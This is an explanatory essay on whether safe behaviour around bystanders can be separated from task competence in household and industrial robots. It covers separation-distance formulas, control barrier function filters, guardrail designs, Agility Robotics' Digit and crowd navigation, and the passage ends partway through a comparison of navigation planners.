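# Is safe behaviour around bystanders separable from task competence in embodied AI?

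## What it would mean for safety around people to be separable

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car. Many of these machines work near bystanders, people who are neither the machine's user nor the object of its task, such as a child in the kitchen or a pedestrian at the kerb. Researchers disagree about how a robot's safe behaviour around bystanders relates to its task competence, which is how reliably and efficiently it reaches its goal, leaving aside its effects on people nearby. Some would put safe behaviour in a separate safety layer, some would train it into the robot along with the task, and some would share knowledge about people between tasks and apply it task by task.

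The question mattered less while each robot had one job. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes most working robots as single-purpose industrial machines that repeat tasks such as spray-painting cars, and puts their number at around 5 million. An engineer can fence off such a machine or write safety rules for its one motion. General-purpose robots are still few and unreliable, but the same article cites a projection of about 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reports on a San Francisco company betting on humanoids to clean people's homes. Nobody can write separate safety rules for every chore in every home.

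### One robot, three jobs

Suppose a household robot shares a kitchen with a small child and her father. It carries a hot pan from the stove to the counter, later wipes the table, and in the afternoon hands the father a pair of scissors. The father has told it once to be careful around the child.

In the pan example, taking care means keeping a distance. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss almost the same case, in which a child walks towards the robot's planned path. They suggest illustrative clearances of 1.0 metre because of the heat and 0.3 metres if collision were the only danger. They also warn against the obvious response of stopping, because the robot would still be holding a hot pan beside a child. Instead, they suggest that it slow down, keep farther away and set the pan down in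 a more distant spot.

Wiping the table calls for much less. The child can stand at the robot's elbow, and if she reaches across, the robot can stop and leave the table half-wiped. A cloth soaked in bleach would need more caution. The scissors are difficult for a different reason. The robot has to bring a blade within reach of one person while keeping it away from another, so a rule that sets the same minimum distance from everyone would make the job impossible. The robot also has to tell the two people apart by their roles. If the father had asked it to give the scissors to the child, she would no longer be a bystander, and the robot would have to decide whether to do the job at all.

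Some facts relevant to the child's safety are the same for every job: she is somewhere in the room, she moves as small children move, and a blow from the arm would hurt her whatever the gripper holds. But the safe distance changes from job to job, and so does the right response when she comes too close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a humanoid from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes round the corner. That response might be good enough when the robot is holding a cloth, but if it were holding a pan of hot oil, it could tip the oil over the child.

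Even how a robot should stop depends on what it is carrying. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the stop took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin sooner, so the robot has to account for the water before a child appears.

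### How a robot turns sensing into motion

A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. Engineers can arrange the system around the policy in two broad ways.

A modular robot system has separate stages, such as perception, prediction, planning and control, joined by fixed interfaces. The perception stage might pass on a short list (child, two metres ahead, walking left), and the later stages work from that list and never handle the camera image. Fixed interfaces also let an engineer replace a stage. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives self-driving cars as an example of a modular system. In a navigation system, the planner chooses the robot's path or its next velocity. Social navigation means moving among people so that they are safe, comfortable and not obstructed. One way to achieve it is to add a social cost to the planner's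 objective, which penalises coming close to people or disturbing them.

An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that turns sensor input into motor commands, with no hand-designed stages in between. Discussion of household robots is now dominated by one kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. It is built on a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. According to the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026), nobody can edit, audit or recombine the competence of a VLA after training. Its weights may encode a response to children, but an engineer cannot extract that response and install it in another robot.

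A safety filter sits between a policy of either sort and the motors. It checks each proposed action and changes it only when the action would lead to a forbidden state. The forbidden states form the failure set, which might contain every state in which a moving robot touches a person. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter must also look ahead and keep the system out of situations from which it may no longer be able to escape failure, such as when an arm is already swinging too fast to brake. A guardrail is a broader safety component that can also reject whole plans or send them back. Kim and colleagues divide theirs into a decision gate, which screens plans, and an action gate, which corrects motor commands and so acts as a safety filter.

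### Three claims in one word

People who call safety "separable" may be making any of three claims. The first, separate enforcement, is that a component other than the policy has final control over the robot's movements while it runs. The second, task-free specification, is that designers can state what must not happen to people without mentioning the robot's task. The third, reuse, is that a robot can learn to keep people safe once and apply what it learned to tasks it has never done. Any of these claims can be true of a robot while another is false.

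In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a filter that works with any controller, a clear example of separate enforcement. Its rules, however, depend on what the robot is holding, as with the hot pan. A language model is given the names of the held object and of each object in the scene, and its answers determine what the filter forbids. For example, the robot may move a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a cup of water. In one scene, human operators steered the arm among books. With a filter that covered only geometry (collisions and the limits of the arm), there were no violations when the arm held the sponge, but when it held the cup of water it broke some rule in about 65% of time steps. With the full filter, there were no violations with either object. This shows that the filter enforced the rules the language model produced, but not whether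 those rules were right. The scenes were also static, with no child walking through them.

Constrained reinforcement learning is the reverse case. Designers define a cost for harmful states separately from the task reward, then train the policy to collect reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit. The cost might be contact with a person, defined the same way for the pan, the cloth and the scissors. After training, though, nothing checks the policy as it runs. Oh and colleagues object that a limit on the average cost still permits a catastrophe on a single run. The benchmark *SafeManip* (2026) also states safety separately from the task, using a general safety text that experimenters can attach to any household instruction. The text ranks safety above success and warns against unintended contact and excessive force, but whether the robot complies still depends on the policy.

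Reuse does not require a separate component or a written rule. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a VLA built on a vision-language model can inherit knowledge that model learned from billions of images and captions on the web. If that knowledge includes the fact that hot pans burn children, the robot has it for every job, even though nobody wrote it as a rule and no filter enforces it. Separate enforcement also does not guarantee reuse. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) found that safety margins chosen for one payload may need retuning for another, even though the filter was outside the policy.

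Safety rules can also be stored separately from a planner and still depend on the task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, keep a library of 93 written safety rules apart from the planner, for use in any tabletop task. Picking the rules that apply is difficult. The team trained a selection model on 50 scenes and tested it on 150 new combinations of task and scene, where it found 37% of the rules that human annotators had marked as applicable and picked exactly the right set in 2.7% of cases. Choosing rules by similarity of meaning found 24% and never picked exactly the right set. A second component, which inspects the finished plan, gave the correct pass-or-fail verdict on up to 97.7% of samples from unseen scenes. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the second component also has more information.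 It receives the task, the image and the plan, so it still depends on the task even though it is separate from the planner.

Keeping the claims apart also narrows a current dispute. Kim and colleagues hold that modular guardrails are necessary, while Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, hold that safety should not be separated from the development of basic capabilities. The first position is mostly about enforcement at run time. Sinha and colleagues object to leaving safety until the robot already works, but they also want guardrails at deployment. They raise a harder problem, which is that a guardrail reused across a robot's many jobs may itself have to be a "safety generalist", with an understanding of hazards as broad as the robot's range of work. Kim and colleagues concede that a guardrail that is itself a large pretrained model may share training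 data with the policy it checks, and therefore share its mistakes.

### Five parts of safety around people

The answer may also differ between the abilities that make up safety around people. Detecting people seems the most portable across tasks, since a child has the same shape whether the robot is holding a pan or a cloth. Even detection depends a little on the task, though. A detector can find two people in the kitchen, but identifying which of them is waiting for the scissors requires the instruction.

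Human motion prediction means forecasting where nearby people will be over the next few seconds. A forecaster trained on how people walk should be useful in any job, but people also react to robots. A child may come closer to see the scissors and back away from a hissing pan, so a forecast that ignores what the robot is doing will sometimes be wrong.

Avoiding harmful contact is the part of safety around people that engineers understand best. Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as staying out of an unsafe set of physical states, and they credit that compact definition with decades of progress. Most of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* concentrate on physical safety. Only harmful contact needs to be avoided, since some jobs, such as bathing a patient, require touching people.

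Keeping a comfortable distance falls under proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another and from machines. A robot can frighten people without injuring them. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026), on caregiving robots, treats injury and comfort differently. It sets a hard limit on how close the robot may be to the person while cutting with a knife, but treats not blocking someone's view of the television as a soft preference, which the robot may give up when safety or feasibility requires it.

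The last part of safety around people is judging what a situation calls for. Sinha and colleagues give the example of handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old, a danger that can't be detected by measuring distance or force. Some evidence suggests this is where current systems fail. CORE, the system in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), infers safety rules from camera images and then enforces them on the robot's motion. Tsai and colleagues report that in 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or drawing the boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

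These parts depend on one another. Sinha and colleagues see no clean line between physical safety and safety that depends on meaning. The pan example supports their view, because the contact-avoiding part can keep a metre away only if the judging part has identified the pan as hot. A camera may not be enough for that, since a hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one, as Tsai and colleagues point out.

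### What would count as evidence

If safety around people is separable, the component that provides it should still protect people when an engineer moves it unchanged to a new task or a new planner. A filter that needs new margins for each payload passes only part of this test. Different moves also test different kinds of separability. Fitting the same filter to a different policy for the same job tests separate enforcement. Keeping the same written rules while the job changes from wiping to carrying tests task-free specification. Training on some jobs before trying others tests reuse.

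The experimenter then has to measure safety and task success separately. The simplest measure of safety is the collision rate, the share of trials that include a forbidden contact. A robot that refuses every job has a collision rate of zero but is useless, and one that always delivers the pan may brush past the child to do it. *SafeManip* counts a task as successful only if the robot completes it without a violation. That is a reasonable standard, but if it were the only score, a robot that gave up and set the pan down safely would be counted as a failure along with one that burned somebody. Tsai and colleagues call giving up safely "safe non-completion", and they want evaluators to distinguish it from both unsafe failure and needless refusal.

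A good score also means little if the hazard never arose. The battery-recycling study warns that differences between filters can reflect whether the policy encountered the hazard at all. A fair trial in the kitchen would therefore send the same child (or a padded dummy) along the same path during all three jobs. Tsai and colleagues propose the reverse test, which keeps the job the same and varies the hazard. The robot hands over a glass that is cold, then warm, then dangerously hot. If it behaves the same way each time, it does not protect people from heat, however well it avoids collisions.

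## The case for a separate safety layer

People who favour a separate safety layer want one part of the robot's control system to do the task and another to protect people. The safety part has final control over the motors and is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The robot's makers can then retrain the task part as often as they like without changing the safety part, even if nobody fully understands how the task part works. Factories have run robots this way for years, and supporters want to do the same with household robots and humanoids, whose policies are much harder to inspect than a factory program.

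### Stopping the machine whatever program it runs

When a robot arm shares floor space with workers, engineers often protect the workers with a horizontally mounted laser scanner. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which the scanner covers an inner "protective field" and a wider "warning field" around it. The arm runs at full speed while both fields are empty. When somebody enters the warning field, the controller slows the arm in proportion to how far in they have come, and it stops the arm when they reach the protective field. If the warning field began at 3 metres and the protective field at 1 metre, the arm would run at half speed when a worker stood 2 metres away. Engineers call this method speed and separation monitoring.

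The controller applies the same speed reduction whether the arm is packing boxes or driving screws, so a programmer can rewrite the task without touching the safety function. The scanner doesn't need to recognise what it detects either. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, point out that existing sensors struggle to tell a person from a driverless cart, so the robot slows down for both. They consider this inefficient and propose thermal cameras, which could detect an operator up to 4 metres away and let the robot maintain its speed near carts. But a robot that treats every obstacle as a person can't mistake a person for a cart, whereas one that relies on a thermal camera might do so when clothing hides most of somebody's body heat.

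Engineers also have to show how reliably the safety function works when parts fail. They grade it by performance level, from a to e, with e the most reliable. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, explain that the function's reaction time has to be a worst-case figure that allows for hardware faults and communication delays. They measured the delay in their own camera-based system, which is a feasibility study, not a certified product. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb, and the researchers timed how long the robot took to slow down. The delay was longest when the bulb lit up just after the camera had taken a picture, because the system then had to do most of its processing twice. Engineers can measure a worst case this way when a function has one narrow job, but it is harder to do for a network that chooses every movement for hundreds of different chores.

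### How much distance is enough

The robot has to stop before a person can reach it. Engineers call the distance this requires the protective separation distance, and Himmelsbach and colleagues set out the formula for it:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. S_r is how far the robot moves before it begins to brake, and S_s is how far it moves while braking. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

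Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake to a stop at a constant rate, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement (S_h) | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's movement while reacting (S_r) | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
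| Robot's movement while braking (S_s) | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Margins (C + Z_d + Z_r) | given | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

More than half of the total comes from the person's walking. Bricher and Müller report that when engineers can't measure a person's speed, they assume 1.6 metres per second, or 2.0 metres per second once the person is within half a metre.

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) uses the formula in reverse, to find the highest speed at which a robot may approach a person from its current distance. If the robot in the example always brakes equally hard, it may approach at 1 metre per second from 1.09 metres away and at about 0.5 metres per second from 0.7 metres. At 0.36 metres, it must already have stopped.

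The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2016. ISO revised its current standard for industrial robot installations, ISO 10218-2, in 2025. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the revision moved the distance formulas into a normative annex, which a company must follow to claim that it meets the standard.

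Both documents also permit a second method, power and force limiting, for jobs in which the robot and the person may touch. The robot can be moving when they touch, as long as the energy it transfers stays below a threshold. The threshold depends on which part of the body the robot might hit, and engineers convert it into another speed limit. A household robot handing over scissors would need something like this, because it can't stay a metre away from the father. But a speed that makes a blunt gripper harmless may be dangerous when the gripper is holding a blade.

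### Where the task gets back in

The distance formula has no term for the robot's job, which is a large part of why it appeals to people who want a separate layer. But the job can still change the distance. If a heavy load doubled the braking time in the example to 0.6 seconds, the distance would rise from 1.09 to 1.72 metres.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) lists payload, heat, wear, floor surface and dirty sensors among the things that change these quantities once a robot is in use. In its worked case, the robot at first needs to be about 1.90 metres from a person. Then its brakes weaken, its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds and its sensors become less certain, and the distance rises to about 2.86 metres. Weaker braking accounts for 0.70 metres of the increase. A person 2 metres away was just far enough from the robot before the change, but at the same 2 metres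 is 0.86 metres too close after it.

Engineers can make the safety rule independent of the task by using worst-case values to calculate the robot's safe distance from people. One distance then covers every job, as long as somebody has set limits on what the robot may carry and how fast it may go. But that distance is larger than most tasks need. A factory may have the floor space for it, but in a kitchen the robot might hardly ever be allowed to move, which is a version of what roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

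The standard gives less support for separability than its formula might suggest. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the text of ISO 10218-2, notes that similar installations can carry different risks, and contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application, which includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot, can be validated as collaborative. So the industry with the best example of separate enforcement does not certify a robot as safe around people independently of its job.

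The standard also covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, where the people allowed near the robot are working adults. It therefore covers a bystander such as a colleague walking past the arm to another machine, but not a child, who may run much faster than 1.6 metres per second and can't be trained to keep out of a marked area.

### Steering round people with a control barrier function

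A scanner like the one described above can only slow the robot along its current path. In a kitchen, a robot would often do better to go around a child than to slow down. Control theorists have a general method for this, the control barrier function, which turns a statement of which states are safe into a limit on the robot's next action.

The engineer first writes a function h(x), where x is the state of the robot and the people around it. The function has to be zero or positive in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. If the robot must stay at least 0.3 metres from a child, a simple choice is h(x) = d − 0.3, where d is the distance between them in metres.

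Next, the engineer limits how quickly h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Far from the child, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer, and at h = 0 the robot may not come any nearer. If the robot starts in a safe state and always meets this condition, it stays in the safe states, because h can at worst decay exponentially, which never takes it below zero.

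The filter then uses the condition to correct the policy. Many times a second, it takes the action u_policy that the policy has proposed and solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

The filter picks the action nearest to the proposal among those that satisfy the condition. If the proposal already satisfies the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

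Suppose α is 1 per second and the robot is 0.8 metres from a child who is standing still. Then h is 0.5, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.5 metres per second. The policy's proposed velocity is 0.9 metres per second towards the child and 0.4 metres per second sideways. Moving sideways doesn't immediately change the distance, so the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.5 and keeps the sideways speed at 0.4. The robot continues with its job on a path that curves away from the child. The filter's calculation doesn't depend on what the job is or how the policy arrived at its proposal.

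The method is harder to apply when the child moves. If she walks towards the robot at 0.8 metres per second from the same distance, the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.3 metres per second. With a wall behind it, the robot has no permitted action, so the optimisation problem has no solution. A real arm also can't change its velocity instantly, so a useful h has to account for the time the robot needs to stop, just as the separation distance does.

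*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) combines the two ideas. The controller predicts how close the robot and person would get if the robot reacted and braked to a stop from its present motion, and it builds the function h from that minimum distance rather than directly from the current distance. The prediction assumes that the person accelerates steadily along the line between them. Real people move more jerkily, so the margin C has to cover the difference. Under these assumptions, a filter can apply the factory's separation rule to any controller.

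Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025) argue for adding a layer of this general kind to a VLA in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*. Such policies usually learn by imitating demonstrations, and no number of safe demonstrations guarantees safe behaviour in a new situation. The most important demonstrations are also the hardest to collect, because people or animals would have to enter the working area of a robot that might hurt them. An engineer can easily write down a rule against collisions, so it seems wasteful, and perhaps reckless, to make a network learn it from data.

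Unlike a barrier function, their layer reshapes every action the policy produces so that the resulting movement stays within the constraints, and it adds a correction that pulls the robot back if a disturbance has pushed it over the limit. It can run faster than the policy, for example 60 times a second when the policy produces 15 actions a second. The layer needs no safety training, and the team attached it to two different policies. Oh et al. have proved that filtering a policy need not make it worse at its task.

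The guarantee requires a mathematical model of how the robot moves, which is usually available, and an exact formula for each constraint, which often isn't. For their tests of picking up and placing objects, Tölle and colleagues themselves drew the boxes around the obstacles, though they expect future systems to automate that step. The obstacles were objects such as boxes and bottles, and none were people. In a shorter paper, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025), the team leaves open how to define safety in a way that would carry over between robots, environments and tasks.

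### Kim and colleagues' argument for several guardrails

A filter enforces whatever constraint the engineer gives it. In a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Kim and colleagues start from the parts of safety that physical constraints don't cover. They divide robot safety into three kinds. Action safety means staying within physical limits, such as by avoiding collisions and excessive force. Decision safety means choosing actions that make sense in context, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable and trustworthy over time.

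No single mechanism covers all three. A collision filter can't detect that handing someone a knife may be dangerous, and a language model that can identify that danger may be too slow to prevent a collision. Kim and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on the policy's training instead of a separate safety layer. First, datasets recorded from real robots contain very few catastrophes, so the policy learns little about the situations that matter most. Second, if a well-trained policy makes a mistake in an unfamiliar setting, nothing stops the robot from acting on it.

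The proposed guardrail has a monitoring layer, which assesses risk, and an intervention layer, which acts on the assessment. The monitoring layer checks what the robot perceives, what it plans and what commands it is about to send, and may have its own sensors. The intervention layer consists of a decision gate for plans and an action gate that every motor command must pass through. When the decision gate rejects a plan, it can prompt the user to clarify what they meant. Each module can be tested or replaced without retraining the whole guardrail.

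The central requirement is that the guardrail be independent of the policy. The two should share no parameters or training objectives, and as little training data as possible. An outside auditor could then examine the guardrail without understanding the policy.

The hot pan example shows how the gates are meant to work together. A decision gate working alone might apply a fixed rule against hot objects near children and cause the stop that Kim and colleagues warn against. In the proposed design, the monitoring layer marks a region around the child that the robot must not enter, and widens it from 0.3 metres to 1.0 metre because the pan is hot. The action gate can enforce this region directly. The decision gate lets the robot continue and intervenes only if the action gate can't keep it outside the region.

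In the barrier function, the constraint h(x) = d − 0.3 becomes h(x) = d − 1.0, and the rest of the calculation stays the same. With α again at 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres from a child who is standing still could approach at up to 1.2 metres per second with empty hands, but at only 0.5 metres per second with the pan. The rule still depends on the task, because something has to supply the new number. Kim and colleagues allow for that, since they want the guardrail to be independent of the policy but are happy for it to use information about what the robot is carrying.

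In the earlier example, the robot needed 1.09 metres to avoid contact. To stop with the pan still a metre from the child, it would have to begin reacting when she was 2.09 metres away. In many kitchens, the robot would have to move much more slowly than 1 metre per second or choose a route that kept the counter between them.

Kim and colleagues argue convincingly that a policy without an outside check is risky and that a collision filter can't detect every kind of danger. Their claim that modular guardrails are *necessary* is harder to establish. They support it with a review of other methods and with worked scenarios, so a better-trained policy with a simple emergency stop might still do as well in practice.

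### When the guardrail and the policy make the same mistakes

The authors concede that a guardrail doesn't make the underlying model any safer or guarantee good decisions. Their most serious concession is that a guardrail may share the policy's mistakes. A filter that measures distance with a laser has little in common with a VLA, but a decision gate that recognises hot pans and judges intentions will probably be a large pretrained model like the policy itself.

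Suppose the policy and the guardrail each misclassify a hot pan as cold in 1 case out of 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in about 1 case out of 10,000. But if they misclassify the same pans, both will be wrong in 1 case out of 100, and the guardrail will have added nothing. Testing each model separately would not reveal the difference, because each model's error rate is the same in both situations. Kim and colleagues call for measures of how much a guardrail and a policy share their risk of failure.

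Their proposal also contains some tension on this point. They suggest that the robot's planning components could learn to stop proposing actions that the gates keep rejecting. The robot would then run more smoothly and stop less often, but a policy that has learned from a gate's decisions is no longer fully independent of that gate.

Large models are also slow, and delay increases the distance the robot must keep from people. If the robot waited one extra second for a decision before braking, the person in the earlier example would cover another 1.6 metres and the robot another metre, so the separation formula would require 3.69 metres instead of 1.09. Kim and colleagues therefore want the action gate to make cautious adjustments on its own while the decision gate is still working. During that second, the child's protection depends on the faster, simpler action gate, which may not yet have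 the information that the pan is hot.

### A humanoid that kneels

Agility Robotics, the maker of the kneeling humanoid, has added a separate safety layer to a machine that can fall over. Its *Built for the Real World*, written before the company launched its current model, describes how its approach changed. Early on, the robot, called Digit, had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because Digit fell whenever the controller lost contact with it.

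Agility next added a separate onboard safety computer, which takes over if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that its safety functions meet performance level d, one step below the top of the scale. The company also added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a controlled halt. Agility still did not consider the robot safe enough around people, and it kept every deployed Digit behind barriers.

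The latest model, Digit 5, came out in September 2026 and can work without barriers. The company has a commercial reason to remove them. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, explains in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) that a warehouse can't put plexiglass walls around each of 150 robots. According to the company's press release, quoted in Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". Sitting makes sense for a two-legged robot because it has less far to fall when it is already close to the floor.

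Digit 5 differs from the laser-scanner cell in how it detects people. McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about humanoids in factories, explains that such a robot must first recognise that it has met a human and not a stone pillar. Digit 5 does this with AI algorithms and several kinds of sensor, so the layer that protects people contains learned components. Agility Robotics acknowledges that the learned components need their own safety evidence, and plans to measure how often they fail and to watch for declining performance after deployment.

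The effect of kneeling depends on what the robot is doing. Digit's predecessor was known for stacking plastic bins, and a robot that kneels during that job mostly loses time, perhaps a lot if people walk past every minute. Digit 5 can carry up to 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms), and kneeling suddenly with a full load might spill it or trap somebody's foot. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told reporters that the response varies with "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". A robot carrying a hot pan would need a response that also depends on its load.

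Legs also weaken the separation between the safety layer and the policy. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, a feasibility study from 2026, tries to calculate how far a humanoid should be from a light curtain, a sensor that detects anyone crossing a line. The calculation needs the robot's stopping time, which depends on the balancing policy and on where the robot is in its stride when the signal arrives. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain, which adds its speed to the person's. The study could only provide a distance based on the longest stop it had measured, and it does not claim that this distance is certified. A safety computer can trigger a stop, but the humanoid still relies on its balancing policy to stop without falling. If engineers retrain that policy, they have to measure the stopping time again.

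Standards for such machines are unfinished. Agility Robotics is helping to write ISO 25785-1, which will cover industrial robots that have to balance to stay upright. The company chose factories first because it can make and check assumptions about the people who work there. It expects shops and homes to need far more advanced technology and stronger evidence that it works.

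## The case for learning safety within each task

The separation formula treats a person as something that may approach at 1.6 metres per second and that the robot must stay away from. Many researchers who build robots for crowded places think this leaves out most of what matters. The formula doesn't account for pedestrians stepping aside for a robot, or for how a child's glance can show where she is about to reach. It also ignores that coming close to somebody may be rude on one errand and necessary on another. These researchers want a robot to learn how to treat bystanders while it learns its task, from the same experience and usually in the same network.

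### People make room for a robot

Robots have worked among museum visitors since the 1990s. According to *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), nearly all the navigation systems that researchers studied before 2010 used one stage to forecast where each person would walk and a second to plan a path around those forecasts.

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the freezing robot problem, a way that planners fail in dense crowds. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classes every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

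Suppose two pedestrians walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor and will reach it in 3 seconds. There are 1.5 metres of clear floor between them and 1.2 metres between each of them and the nearer wall. The robot needs a clear width of 0.9 metres, so it could now fit through any of the three spaces. But the planner can't predict exactly where the pedestrians will be in 3 seconds, so it adds a margin on both sides of each person, which grows by 0.2 metres for every second of prediction. At 3 seconds each margin is 0.6 metres, which leaves 0.3 metres in the middle and 0.6 metres by each wall, so the robot stops. If more people are following, it may stand there for a long time.

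If a better forecast kept the margin from growing beyond 0.2 metres, the middle space would still be 1.1 metres wide and the robot could go through. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, accepts that better forecasts work in sparse crowds, but argues that forecasting errors are not the main cause of freezing. Suppose the corridor is narrower and the pedestrians walk shoulder to shoulder, with 0.7 metres between them and 0.8 metres on either side. Even with no margin, a perfect forecast of where each would walk if the robot weren't there leaves no gap as wide as the 0.9 metres the robot needs. But each would probably move 0.15 metres aside on seeing the robot, as they would for another person, widening the gap between them to 1 metre. The forecast misses this because it leaves out how people respond to the robot.

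Trautman therefore forecasts the robot and the people together. In simplified form, the probability of a combination of paths is

p(r, a, b) ∝ ψ(r, a, b) · p(r) · p(a) · p(b)

Here r is the robot's path, a and b are the pedestrians' paths, and the three probabilities describe where each would go alone. The function ψ is close to 0 when any two paths come too near each other and close to 1 otherwise. The planner looks for a probable combination of paths and sends the robot along the r in that combination.

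Suppose the pedestrians, if alone, would have a 90% chance of walking straight on and a 10% chance of drifting apart. If the robot goes through the middle, ψ might be 0.01 for walking straight on and 0.9 for drifting apart. Multiplying each probability by its ψ gives 0.009 and 0.09, so in the model drifting apart is now ten times as probable as walking straight on. Choosing the robot's path has changed the pedestrian forecast, which can't happen when forecasting finishes before planning starts.

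Trautman tested this approach in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version of the joint planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not account for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Freezing is dangerous as well as inconvenient, because a planner that finds no clear path may swerve. In one run, the robot hit a wall while moving out of people's way.

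Newer planners still freeze. Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception*, simulated a recent planner that calculates collision risk from uncertain forecasts. The planner ran out of time in 18.5% of trials in their main test. When the forecasts became too uncertain, every path it sampled had a high probability of collision.

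This is strong evidence against predicting first and planning second, but weaker evidence for learning safety within each task. Trautman's planner is not an end-to-end policy, and its model of how people make room could serve a robot carrying plates as well as one carrying post. A separate forecaster could also overcome the objection if it predicted how people would respond to each of the planner's candidate paths. The case for learning safety within each task also depends on people responding differently to robots doing different jobs. That is plausible for a child who approaches the scissors and backs away from the pan, but the dining-hall runs did not test it.

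Expecting people to cooperate is also risky. If the pedestrians are looking at their phones, they won't move aside, and ψ underestimates the chance of a collision. A small child may not know to move. A robot that relies on people to make room still needs a way to stop when they don't.

### What gets lost between stages

A planner that receives only "child, two metres ahead, walking left" from the perception stage can't respond to her looking at the scissors or starting to reach out. An end-to-end policy receives the whole image and can, in principle, learn to respond to either.

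Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *NavIsaacLab*, criticise many learned navigation policies for receiving only people's positions and velocities. They list gaze, gesture and body orientation as further clues to what somebody is about to do. Their own policy adds body orientation, since a person who has turned towards a doorway may be about to walk through it. A separate network supplies the orientation by estimating people's poses in the camera image, so the engineers kept the interface between perception and navigation and passed one more clue through it. Engineers can do this for any clue they think of, so the argument for end-to-end learning is strongest for clues nobody has thought of.

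Van Der Meer and colleagues provide a clearer example of an interface losing important information. They connected several existing planners to the same learned perception stage, which turns laser scans into a list of people with positions and velocities. In one set of simulations, every obstacle was a person standing still, and the perception stage sometimes failed to recognise them. Two planners that used only the list, CADRL and SARL, hit a standing person in 36.3% and 20.0% of trials. The team's own policy, JESSI, hit nobody; it uses both the list and features taken directly from the laser scan.

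But end-to-end learning wasn't the only fix. Another planner in the test, DIR-SAFE, got its information about people from the same perception stage but had a built-in restriction on moving into obstacles, and it hit a standing person in 0.1% of trials. A simple check that doesn't need to recognise people, like the factory's laser scanner, would catch most of the same mistakes.

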